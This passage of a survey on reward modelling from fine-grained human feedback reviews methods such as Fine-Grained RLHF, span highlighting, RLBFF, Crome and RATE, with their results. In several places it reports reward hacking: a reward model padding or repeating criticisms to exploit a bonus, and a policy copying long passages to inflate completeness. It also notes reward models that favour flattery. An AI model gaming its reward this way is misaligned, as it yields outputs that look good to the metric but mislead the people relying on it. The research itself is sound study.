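The reward model can also exploit the bonus. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, it wrote far too many criticisms, since writing more could match more of the person's. When they rewarded F1, it repeated the same criticism over and over after long training. They then instructed the model that counts the matches to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

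Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in their main dataset have human critiques. A second model learns to predict the bonus for the rest, and the researchers keep updating it as the critiques change. Without these updates, its predictions became less accurate during training.

With the same data and settings, the bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, against 61.6% for training on choices alone. But the seven scores they list for their method average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points, not three. They also trained a policy on each reward model. Four language models acting as judges preferred the answers from the policy trained with the bonus 52% of the time, preferred the other policy's 39% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The preferred policy's answers were also shorter, so padding doesn't explain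 its lead.

The gain nearly disappeared in a later test by another group. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. They also tested a more detailed method, which turns each human critique into a list of points that a good assessment of that pair should cover. The method then checks whether the reward model's critique gets each point right, gets it wrong or leaves it out. A generator learns to write similar lists for pairs without human critiques.

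| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Lists of points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

A policy trained with the list-based Gemma model also followed instructions better. It scored 87.1% on a standard test, compared with 83.7% for training on choices alone and 84.8% before this training. Some of the improvement may come from a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which helped prepare the lists and check critiques against them.

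The lists still depended on whole-response comparisons. During training, Li and colleagues kept adjusting the generator so that its lists gave higher scores to critiques that led to correct choices. When they instead froze the generator after it had learned from human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result of training on choices alone.

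## Marking errors by type and location

An annotator can mark each error in a single answer and label its type, instead of explaining a choice between two answers. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on such marks in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* and compared it with one that learned from the same workers' overall preferences. Unlike ordinary RLHF, their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, gives the policy a separate score for each type of error and links each score to the part of the answer it refers to.

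### Three types of error

The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a paragraph, using a few Wikipedia passages. The policy was T5-large, a very small model by current standards, which had already learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Workers read one of its answers to each of about 3,350 other questions and looked for three types of error:

| Type of error | Unit | Reward model's output |
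|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Facts that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence | 1 for no error, −1 for an error |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A number, higher for a more complete answer |

In an answer about ibuprofen, a worker might mark a sentence about the drug's history as irrelevant and a claim that the drug can't affect blood pressure as incorrect. If the passages mentioned a pharmacist but the answer didn't, the worker would also mark the answer as incomplete.

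A program, rather than the workers, compared answers for completeness. Each worker rewrote the answer to fix its errors, and the program matched the corrected version to the passage sentences it drew on. This gave a list of the information a complete answer should contain. The program then matched four other answers from the policy to the passage in the same way and, in each pair, treated the answer that missed less of the list as the winner. The completeness model learned from 6,821 such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

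### A reward for each part of the answer

In ordinary RLHF, the policy gets one score at the end of its answer. In Wu and colleagues' method, it gets each score at the last token of the part that the score refers to, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t ends part j] · w_k · R_k(j) − β log(P(t) / P₀(t))

The first sum runs over the three types of error, and the second over the parts the answer is divided into for that type. The square bracket equals 1 if token t is the last one in part j and 0 otherwise. R_k is the reward model's output, and w_k is its weight. The last term is the usual penalty for drift, where P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current and original policies give to the token. The researchers chose weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness after searching for values that let all three rewards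 rise during training.

For example, the answer "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so ask a pharmacist first" has two relevant parts, which score 0.3 each, and one correct statement, which scores 0.5. Its total is 1.1 before the completeness score and the penalty. If the answer also included the sentence "It went on sale in Britain in 1969", and the passages confirmed it, that sentence would lose 0.3 for irrelevance but gain 0.5 for accuracy, raising the total to 1.3. A short, true digression can raise the total because the formula adds up the scores without dividing by the number of sentences.

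### Comparison with overall preferences

For the baseline, the same workers compared four answers to each question, which makes six pairs. They considered every error they could find but didn't mark any. This took about six minutes per question, the same as marking and correcting one answer. Dropping ties left 14,981 pairs for training an ordinary reward model.

The preference model predicted the preferred answer in only 57.2% of new pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective to judge than a specific fault. But the completeness labels may simply have been easier to learn, because a program assigned them by a fixed rule, while the preference labels came from people, who are less consistent.

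The other two reward models correctly classified 69.6% of sentence parts and 77.8% of sentences, respectively. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because 68% of the labeled sentences in the training data had no factual error. A model that never reported an error would do fairly well.

The policy improved despite these imperfect reward models. Workers who evaluated answers to 200 test questions found fewer factual errors and less irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in its answers than in those of the preference-trained policy. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. The preference-trained policy made far fewer factual errors than the original model but was more often irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Workers can penalize irrelevance when they compare whole responses, but that didn't guarantee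 that the policy would learn to avoid it.

Workers preferred the new policy's answer overall in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the preference-trained policy's in 24.5% (49 wins), and called the other 45% ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. A gap at least as large as the one in completeness, 39 wins against 19, would occur only about 1% of the time. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of improvement on the attributes in the reward, but weak evidence that people liked the answers more.

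### Location without error types

Location and type changed together in this comparison, so we can't credit the improvement to separate attributes alone. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the location. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1. One policy received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity score of its finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had lowered the toxicity score of the text so far.

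Suppose a text's toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.5 after two and 0.4 after three. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1, which add up to −0.4, while the reward for the finished text is 0.6. The sum and the whole-text reward always differ by 1, so they rank all texts identically, but the sentence rewards also give the policy the largest penalty for the second sentence, which raised toxicity the most.

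The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 for the model trained with a single reward at the end of the text, and 0.081 for the model trained with sentence rewards. The model trained with sentence rewards had a weaker drift penalty, chosen so that both trained models would write about equally fluent text, and the tool that supplied the rewards also measured the result. Still, locating errors seems to help even when the definition of a good text stays the same, and this may explain some of the gain in question answering.

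*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* describes a version for human preferences that also doesn't label error types. Annotators made the smallest edits that would improve the losing answer in each pair. These edits were used to train a reward model that scores each token. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this raised the policy's win rate against a reference model by up to 5.1%.

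### Changing the weights

Separate reward models make it possible to change what the policy writes without collecting new feedback. Wu and colleagues kept the weights on facts and completeness fixed and varied the weight on relevance. The reward models gave these scores:

| Relevance weight | Parts without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
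|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Wu and colleagues present this as a way to serve users who want shorter or longer answers. It also shows how much the results depend on weights that no annotator supplied. The annotators' marks were identical in all three cases, but halving one of the weights made the answers almost 50% longer.

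The researchers suggest that a high weight on relevance discourages the policy from quoting background information, which makes answers shorter, less complete and less accurate. This is consistent with the sum, in which the sentence about 1969 gains 0.1 points when the relevance weight is 0.4, 0.2 points when it's 0.3 and 0.3 points when it's 0.2.

### Removing an attribute

The researchers also trained policies with one of the three reward models missing. They still used all three to score the results, along with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written answer:

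| Rewards in training | No relevance errors | No factual errors | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 38.5 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 43.6 | 94 |

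Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers approached the 200-token limit. Asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012, it recounted the accident, the salvage and the towing, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factual reward, it replied only that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion. That was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

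The copying arose because the reward no longer included relevance, not because anyone had misjudged it. The policy's answers became less relevant while improving on an attribute the reward still included. This was reward hacking, since completeness nearly tripled while the answers became less like those people write.

The share of sentences without factual errors also fell, although the factual reward was still in place. The total factual reward can rise despite this because it is summed over sentences. Before weighting, the average reward per sentence is 0.65 when 82.5% of sentences are correct and 0.54 when 77.1% are. But the answers were 76% longer, so if sentences stayed the same length, the total factual reward rose by about 47%.

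In this experiment, the researchers knew that relevance was missing because they had removed it. A designer who had never thought of relevance would have seen completeness rise steeply and might have taken that for success.

### From marked passages to training pairs

A newer method turns the marks into pairs of answers, so it needs neither separate reward models nor weights. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). The model answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia articles and research papers. Annotators read two answers to each question and highlighted whatever they liked or disliked. For each highlight, they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It states something that's factually wrong", and could add their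 own. They then chose the better answer.

Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The whole procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing a winner alone, presumably because most of the time went into reading.

The model then revised its own answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. An answer with four disliked passages produces four revisions, and each revision counts as better than the version before it. From 277 answers, the researchers obtained 1,303 training pairs in this way. They trained the model on these pairs with methods like DPO, and did the same with several other kinds of pair. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge compared answers to 138:

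| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first revision | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its last revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive revisions, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

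Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. The model using all successive revisions leads the model using ordinary choices by 169 points, which means that human judges would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough because there were so few prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons.

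Each pair of successive revisions resembles a controlled pair, since the two versions should differ only in the repair of one fault. But isolating the fault doesn't seem to explain the gain. Pairing the original answer with its last revision, which differs from it by several repairs, worked nearly as well, and the differences among the last three rows of the table are too small to be reliable. In all the successful methods, a model rewrote the answer in response to criticism.

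It's also unclear how much the human criticism contributed. A model might also improve its answers by revising them without any marks, but the comparison didn't test this. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't tried feedback from a language model, and that it's unknown whether the method would improve the most capable models.

People also did not confirm that each revision was better than the last. The researchers acknowledge that an answer halfway through a series of repairs may be inconsistent in style or purpose, and therefore worse than the original. The training labels thus depend on how well the model repaired each fault, even if the annotators judged the faults correctly. Standard DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on these nearly identical pairs of answers, so the researchers used a variant designed for such pairs.

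### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Marks and preferences are hard to compare fairly if they come from different answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoided this problem by collecting two kinds of judgment on the same pairs. Annotators gave each answer the five HelpSteer2 ratings, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known winners:

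| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

The researchers multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. This closed most of the gap between preferences and ratings. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

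The best single set of labels was the helpfulness rating, which is a judgment of the whole answer. Adding correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity lowered accuracy slightly. So the result supports rating answers individually about as much as comparing them, but it doesn't support splitting quality into these five attributes. Ratings and preferences contained much the same information, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, which may be why combining the labels helped.

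The annotators had also written why they preferred each answer. A model trained to write such a justification before choosing scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. The training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the researchers caution that a larger or more structured set of explanations could give a different result.

### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

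Fixed lists of attributes can leave out whatever mattered most in a particular answer. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew the attributes from people's comments instead. They started with a dataset in which up to three annotators had each written a paragraph about an answer. A language model extracted the principles behind each comment, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. It had to cite the words in the comment that supported each principle.

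The researchers discarded principles that an answer only partly satisfied, and kept the others only if every annotator of that answer had raised a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging the annotators' versions left 33,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes any fault that only one annotator noticed, such as the suggestion to skip blood pressure tablets in the earlier example.

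The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no)

If it gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the reward is about 2.2, and if it gives 50%, the reward is 0. The researchers compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers:

| Benchmark | Principles | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
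| RM-Bench, all pairs | 83.6% | 78.5% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.3% | 68.9% |

In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better answer is also the one with more detail and formatting, while in the hard pairs the worse answer is. The preference model scored 25 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, and the principle model scored only 5 points lower. One would expect this difference if asking only about accuracy reduced the bonus for style.

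However, the researchers chose the principle model's principle for each category of test question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. Most of the advantage over preferences on JudgeBench therefore came from choosing the principle. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, they used "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning, so they may have selected principles partly by their test scores.

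They also trained Qwen3-32B as a policy with each approach. On Arena Hard v2, a test in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, its score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with principles and to 47.5 with preferences. But for this experiment the researchers used the principles with a different reward model, which reasons at length before each verdict and needs about a hundred times as much computation. The preference model scores answers immediately, so the extra reasoning may account for some of the difference. The researchers also didn't adjust the scores for length and formatting, because they couldn't reproduce the adjustment reliably.

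More reasoning didn't make the reward model better at every principle. On a test of seven qualities, including clarity, relevance and lack of repetition, the reasoning model scored 83.8%, against 91.6% for the simple principle model and 89.5% for the preference model. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained extensively in mathematics and coding give too much weight to correctness, even when the task is to judge another quality.

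During policy training, the reward for each answer depended only on the principle attached to that training example, so an inaccurate answer could earn the full reward if the principle was clarity. This method has no explicit weights, but a principle that appears in more examples still has more influence on the policy. Clarity, accuracy and relevance appeared most often. Their influence therefore depended on how often annotators mentioned them and how often the filter found agreement, neither of which measures what trade-offs people would accept.

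## Editing responses so that one attribute changes

To get a comparison on one attribute, a designer can have a language model rewrite an answer so that the attribute gets better or worse, then record the better version as the winner. The instruction to the rewriter supplies the label, so nobody has to judge the pair. The label is right only if the rewriter followed the instruction and changed nothing else that matters, and if people would prefer the version recorded as the winner.

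### Opposite prompts and minimal revisions

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) was an early method for producing contrasting responses without editing. A model responded to each prompt twice, once with a note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. The response to the harmless note was automatically labeled as preferred. The two notes were worded as similarly as possible so that the responses would differ little in other ways. Even so, a note can still change other attributes, just as the earlier instruction to sound cautious produced refusals.

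The usual alternative was to sample two responses to the same prompt and have a model pick the better one. Yang and colleagues argued that such responses are often too alike for a weak model to judge reliably. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data, human judges rated the policy trained on opposite prompts more helpful than the one trained on the model's choices, by 5.88 to 3.12, where 4.5 each is a tie. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced the data, the ratings were 4.51 and 4.49. Opposite prompts probably helped less here because the larger model's choices were more accurate.

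A revised answer stays closer to the original than a new answer would. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers from Llama 3 8B, and counted each revision as the winner. Training on 32,000 such pairs improved Llama's score on a difficult benchmark by 7.65%. These pairs gave better results than pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winner from scratch, so the gain didn't come only from having a stronger model write the winners.

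These pairs are minimal, but they don't isolate an attribute, because the instructions were to improve clarity, correctness and engagement all at once. One revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but also adds that the city is an iconic culinary capital. By one measure of shared vocabulary, an answer and its revision overlapped by 43%, compared with 39% for two separate answers from Llama. The earlier results with highlighted passages also suggest that isolating an attribute isn't essential.

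### Raising and lowering one attribute at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate attributes with a method called Crome. It starts from about 60,000 ordinary comparisons in UltraFeedback. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, then describes what raises or lowers each one. The paper calls these attributes *causal*, and calls features such as length and formatting *spurious* if they merely accompany good answers.

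Gemini then edits both answers in the original comparison, making the winner worse and the loser better on one attribute at a time. This gives up to ten new pairs, each with an original answer and its edited version. Gemini is also instructed to check that each edit substantially changed the intended attribute and left the others alone.

Suppose the losing answer about ibuprofen is "Yes, that's fine", and Gemini makes it more accurate by replacing it with the warning about blood pressure and the advice to ask a pharmacist. The edited answer is also much longer, so the new pair has the same flaw as the data in the earlier calculation.

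### Ties under an unrelated question

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits also change other features. To offset this, they pair the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as how to repot a fern, and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with the fern, so the difference in accuracy shouldn't matter, but one answer is still longer. If the reward model scores the longer one higher, training on the tie label penalizes the model, even if nobody has identified length as a problem.

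A filter then removes pairs that would teach the model little. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scores each new pair, and the pair stays only if that model gives the right winner a probability below 80% or, for a tie, strays more than 20 points from 50%. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. Training minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − λ Σ ½[log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

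The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, and the second covers the ties. The second term has the opposite sign in the paper, which must be a mistake because it would encourage unequal scores. The researchers set λ to 1. A tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.81 if they differ by one point, and 1.13 if they differ by two.

The earlier candidate weights show what the tie contributes:

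| Points for accuracy and length | Accurate, long answer preferred (ibuprofen question) | Same answer preferred (fern question) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 73% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) for relevant answers, (0, 0) for others | 88% | 50% |

Among the first three candidates, only the true weights fit the tie. The last candidate also fits, because a reward model can learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect of the ties similarly, saying that the model learns to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A policy could therefore still gain reward by padding answers that stay on topic.

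Tie labels can also stop a reward model from rewarding qualities that people want. A warm answer about ibuprofen is still warm under a question about ferns, so the tie label discourages rewarding warmth just as it discourages rewarding length. The reward model stops rewarding both if this effect carries over to ordinary questions, but it may go on rewarding both if the effect is limited to irrelevant answers. Warmth is protected because it is on Gemini's list, so there are edited pairs in which the warmer version wins. For an attribute missing from the list, only the original comparisons support rewarding it.

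The researchers also tested other kinds of tie. They paraphrased answers, or rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. Every kind improved on training without ties. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best results on the standard benchmark, and ties that matched the content gave the best results on a test of robustness to superficial changes. So the ties affect how the model scores relevant answers, at least in part.

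### Results on benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, a 2024 method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions but edits nothing. These are the results for Bradley-Terry models based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
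| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

reWordBench applies changes such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant code to RewardBench's questions and answers. Crome's lead there supports the claim that it relies less on superficial features, and the researchers never trained it on those particular changes. Most of its lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from safety, and it does worse on the hard chat questions.

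The editor's ability accounts for part of the gain. With a reward model that reads both answers together, Crome scored 5.3 points higher than RRM on RewardBench and 8.0 points higher on reWordBench. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, these leads fell to 2.6 and 3.2 points. They see the remaining lead as evidence for the method itself. But neither baseline learned from a model's edits, and when an editor fixes a wrong answer, the reward model also learns which answer is right. A baseline trained on the same editor's judgments of ordinary pairs would help separate the effect of the method from that of the editor's knowledge.

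### Choosing the best of several answers

The researchers used Crome's scores for *best-of-n selection* rather than to train a policy. In this method, a fixed model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising n tests the reward model harder, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that it mistakenly scores too highly.

GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome selected with those that the ordinary reward model selected. When the models chose from 4 answers, Crome's choice won 28% of the comparisons, lost 14% and tied the rest. When they chose from 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome therefore won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, and its lead grew because there were fewer ties. Ties were probably more common with 4 answers because two reward models often pick the same one from so few. GPT-4's instructions were to focus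 on content and largely disregard style, length and politeness, which is the standard that Crome's training was meant to teach.

The effect of choosing from more samples is clearer in the safety results. On a set of harmful requests, increasing the number of samples from two to 32 raised the share that got a harmful answer from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Refusals of harmless requests fell with both. Choosing from more samples therefore favored answers that complied, and Crome reduced the increase in harmful answers but did not prevent it.

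### Canceling the side effects of a rewrite

An alternative to training against side effects is to measure them. RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, estimates how much an attribute changes a reward model's score. It compares the two rewrites described earlier, one that changes the attribute and one that changes it back, and ignores the original. For a response y that lacks the attribute, the estimated effect is

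R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

where R is the score and Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that adds the attribute. For a response that has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. Averaging over many responses gives the overall effect.

The researchers tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with one. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Comparing these two scores suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again but had no typos, also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate for this review is zero. Across the dataset, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

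Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. Side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the score must simply add to that of everything else. Spelling corrections fit the first assumption, but the extra length in the ibuprofen answer doesn't. Suppose a reward model gives one point each for accuracy and length, and half a point for clean spelling:

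| Version | Accuracy | Length | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Inaccurate | Short | Typos | 0 |
| First rewrite | Accurate | Long | Clean | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite | Inaccurate | Short | Clean | 0.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of 2.5 points for accuracy. RATE gives 2 because the effect of spelling cancels. The effect of length doesn't cancel, because adding the warning lengthens the answer and removing it shortens the answer. Two points is a correct estimate of how much the whole edit changes this reward model's score, but accuracy alone accounts for only one of those points.

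The theory behind Crome similarly assumes that editing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Under this assumption, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with enough edited pairs, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. A feature that is identical in both versions can't explain why one is preferred, so a thousand such features do little harm. The assumption fails when correcting the ibuprofen answer also makes it longer.

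Stricter editing rules can prevent some unintended changes. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a fixed set of operations, such as cutting redundant text, and discards an edited answer if it shares less than 55% of its tokens with the original. For structured material, the edit must also preserve every number. These checks catch edits that change too much, but they can miss a one-word change that reverses the meaning, such as "ibuprofen is safe" becoming "ibuprofen is unsafe."

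### When people disagree with the label

RATE measures which attributes raise a reward model's scores, and these may differ from the attributes people value. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to make pairs of responses that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. Across reward models and language models used as judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

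The researchers then retrained the reward models on edited data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

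Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did. The new data always labeled the answer with the list as the worse one, so retraining made the models favor lists less than people do. The edits may have worked as intended, but the designer had wrongly assumed that lists were a fault. Asking people which version they preferred, before choosing the labels, would have exposed the mistake.

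A designer also has to find the features to edit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose behaviors that might explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. It tested each proposal by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For one reward model, this happened with 36% of GPT-4o's proposals and 48% of those from the best trained explainer. The remaining proposals may have been wrong, or the edits may have changed something else.

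He and colleagues then picked out the behaviors that seemed unrelated to quality and, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done, inserted them into losing answers. They report that retraining on these pairs reduced reward hacking on benchmarks. Their method removes the need to guess the behaviors in advance, but someone still has to decide which are faults.

### What happens to attributes nobody edits

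*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) had already found limits to edited training data in a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People had made small edits that changed the right answer, such as replacing "eating" with "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, a model can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children", because the edits don't distinguish important features they leave unchanged from irrelevant ones.

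In one set of experiments, a model trained on edits that inserted words scored 55% on examples where the edit changed a negation, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones. Very small edits may be part of the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on looser edits made by a model gave better results than training on minimal edits made by people on most tests with unfamiliar kinds of text.

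Crome edits five attributes for each question and keeps the original comparisons, so this problem should affect it less. But the same logic applies to any attribute missing from Gemini's list, such as whether an answer includes unrequested dangerous advice.

### Which attributes can vary alone

Srivastava and colleagues give a full example that shows how hard it is to separate attributes. The user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. These were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but Gemini lists explaining how each cause leads to warming as a way to improve each of the first three. To make the losing answer more accurate, it adds that greenhouse gases trap heat, and to make it more complete, it adds almost the same words. The reward model therefore learns nearly the same distinction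 from the accuracy pair and the completeness pair.

The check for unwanted changes also misses some. To make the winning answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation that the gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. To make it less concise, Gemini added repetition, but also a claim that clearing trees causes warming because the land then reflects sunlight, although reflecting sunlight would cool the land. Both edits passed the check, though it rejected Gemini's attempt to make the losing answer more concise.

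Some of these changes are accidents that a more careful editor could avoid. Others are unavoidable, because one attribute partly consists of another:

| Edit | What else changes | Can a better editor avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the spelling | Nothing | Yes |
| Change "can't raise blood pressure" to "can raise blood pressure" | Almost nothing, if the rest of the answer still fits | Usually |
| Turn a paragraph into a list | Some wording and rhythm | Mostly |
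| Add a missing warning | Length and completeness | Only by cutting or compressing something else |
| Make the answer more concise | Length, or the amount of information | No |
| Make the answer more helpful | Accuracy, completeness or clarity | No |

Whether an edit can change accuracy alone depends on the error. A designer can correct a false statement without changing the answer's length, but correcting a misleading omission requires adding text. Pairs that swap one fact for another isolate accuracy better, but a reward model trained only on those pairs may not learn to penalize misleading omissions.

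Length poses the same difficulty. Crome treats it as spurious, but Gemini's list for the global warming question includes conciseness, which means using no more words than the content needs. The two labels conflict unless the reward model can distinguish necessary words from unnecessary ones, which requires judging the content as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a "length" edit adds technical language, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a point about cortisol to a sentence on the benefits of exercise. Someone may prefer the longer version for those facts rather than for its length.

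*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* avoids rewriting responses by separating relevant from irrelevant factors inside the reward model's numerical representation. This eliminates clumsy edits, but it can't separate completeness from the words an answer needs to be complete. When attributes are linked in this way, a designer can ask people to compare whole responses, such as a short answer without a warning and a longer one with it. This comparison measures the combined value of the added completeness and length. Separating their effects requires further comparisons in which the extra words add no useful content.

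## How consistently annotators answer each kind of question

Every method described so far relies on people to compare answers, mark errors or confirm that an edited answer is worse. If people answer narrow questions more consistently than broad ones, that's a reason to split feedback into parts, though consistency can mean several things.

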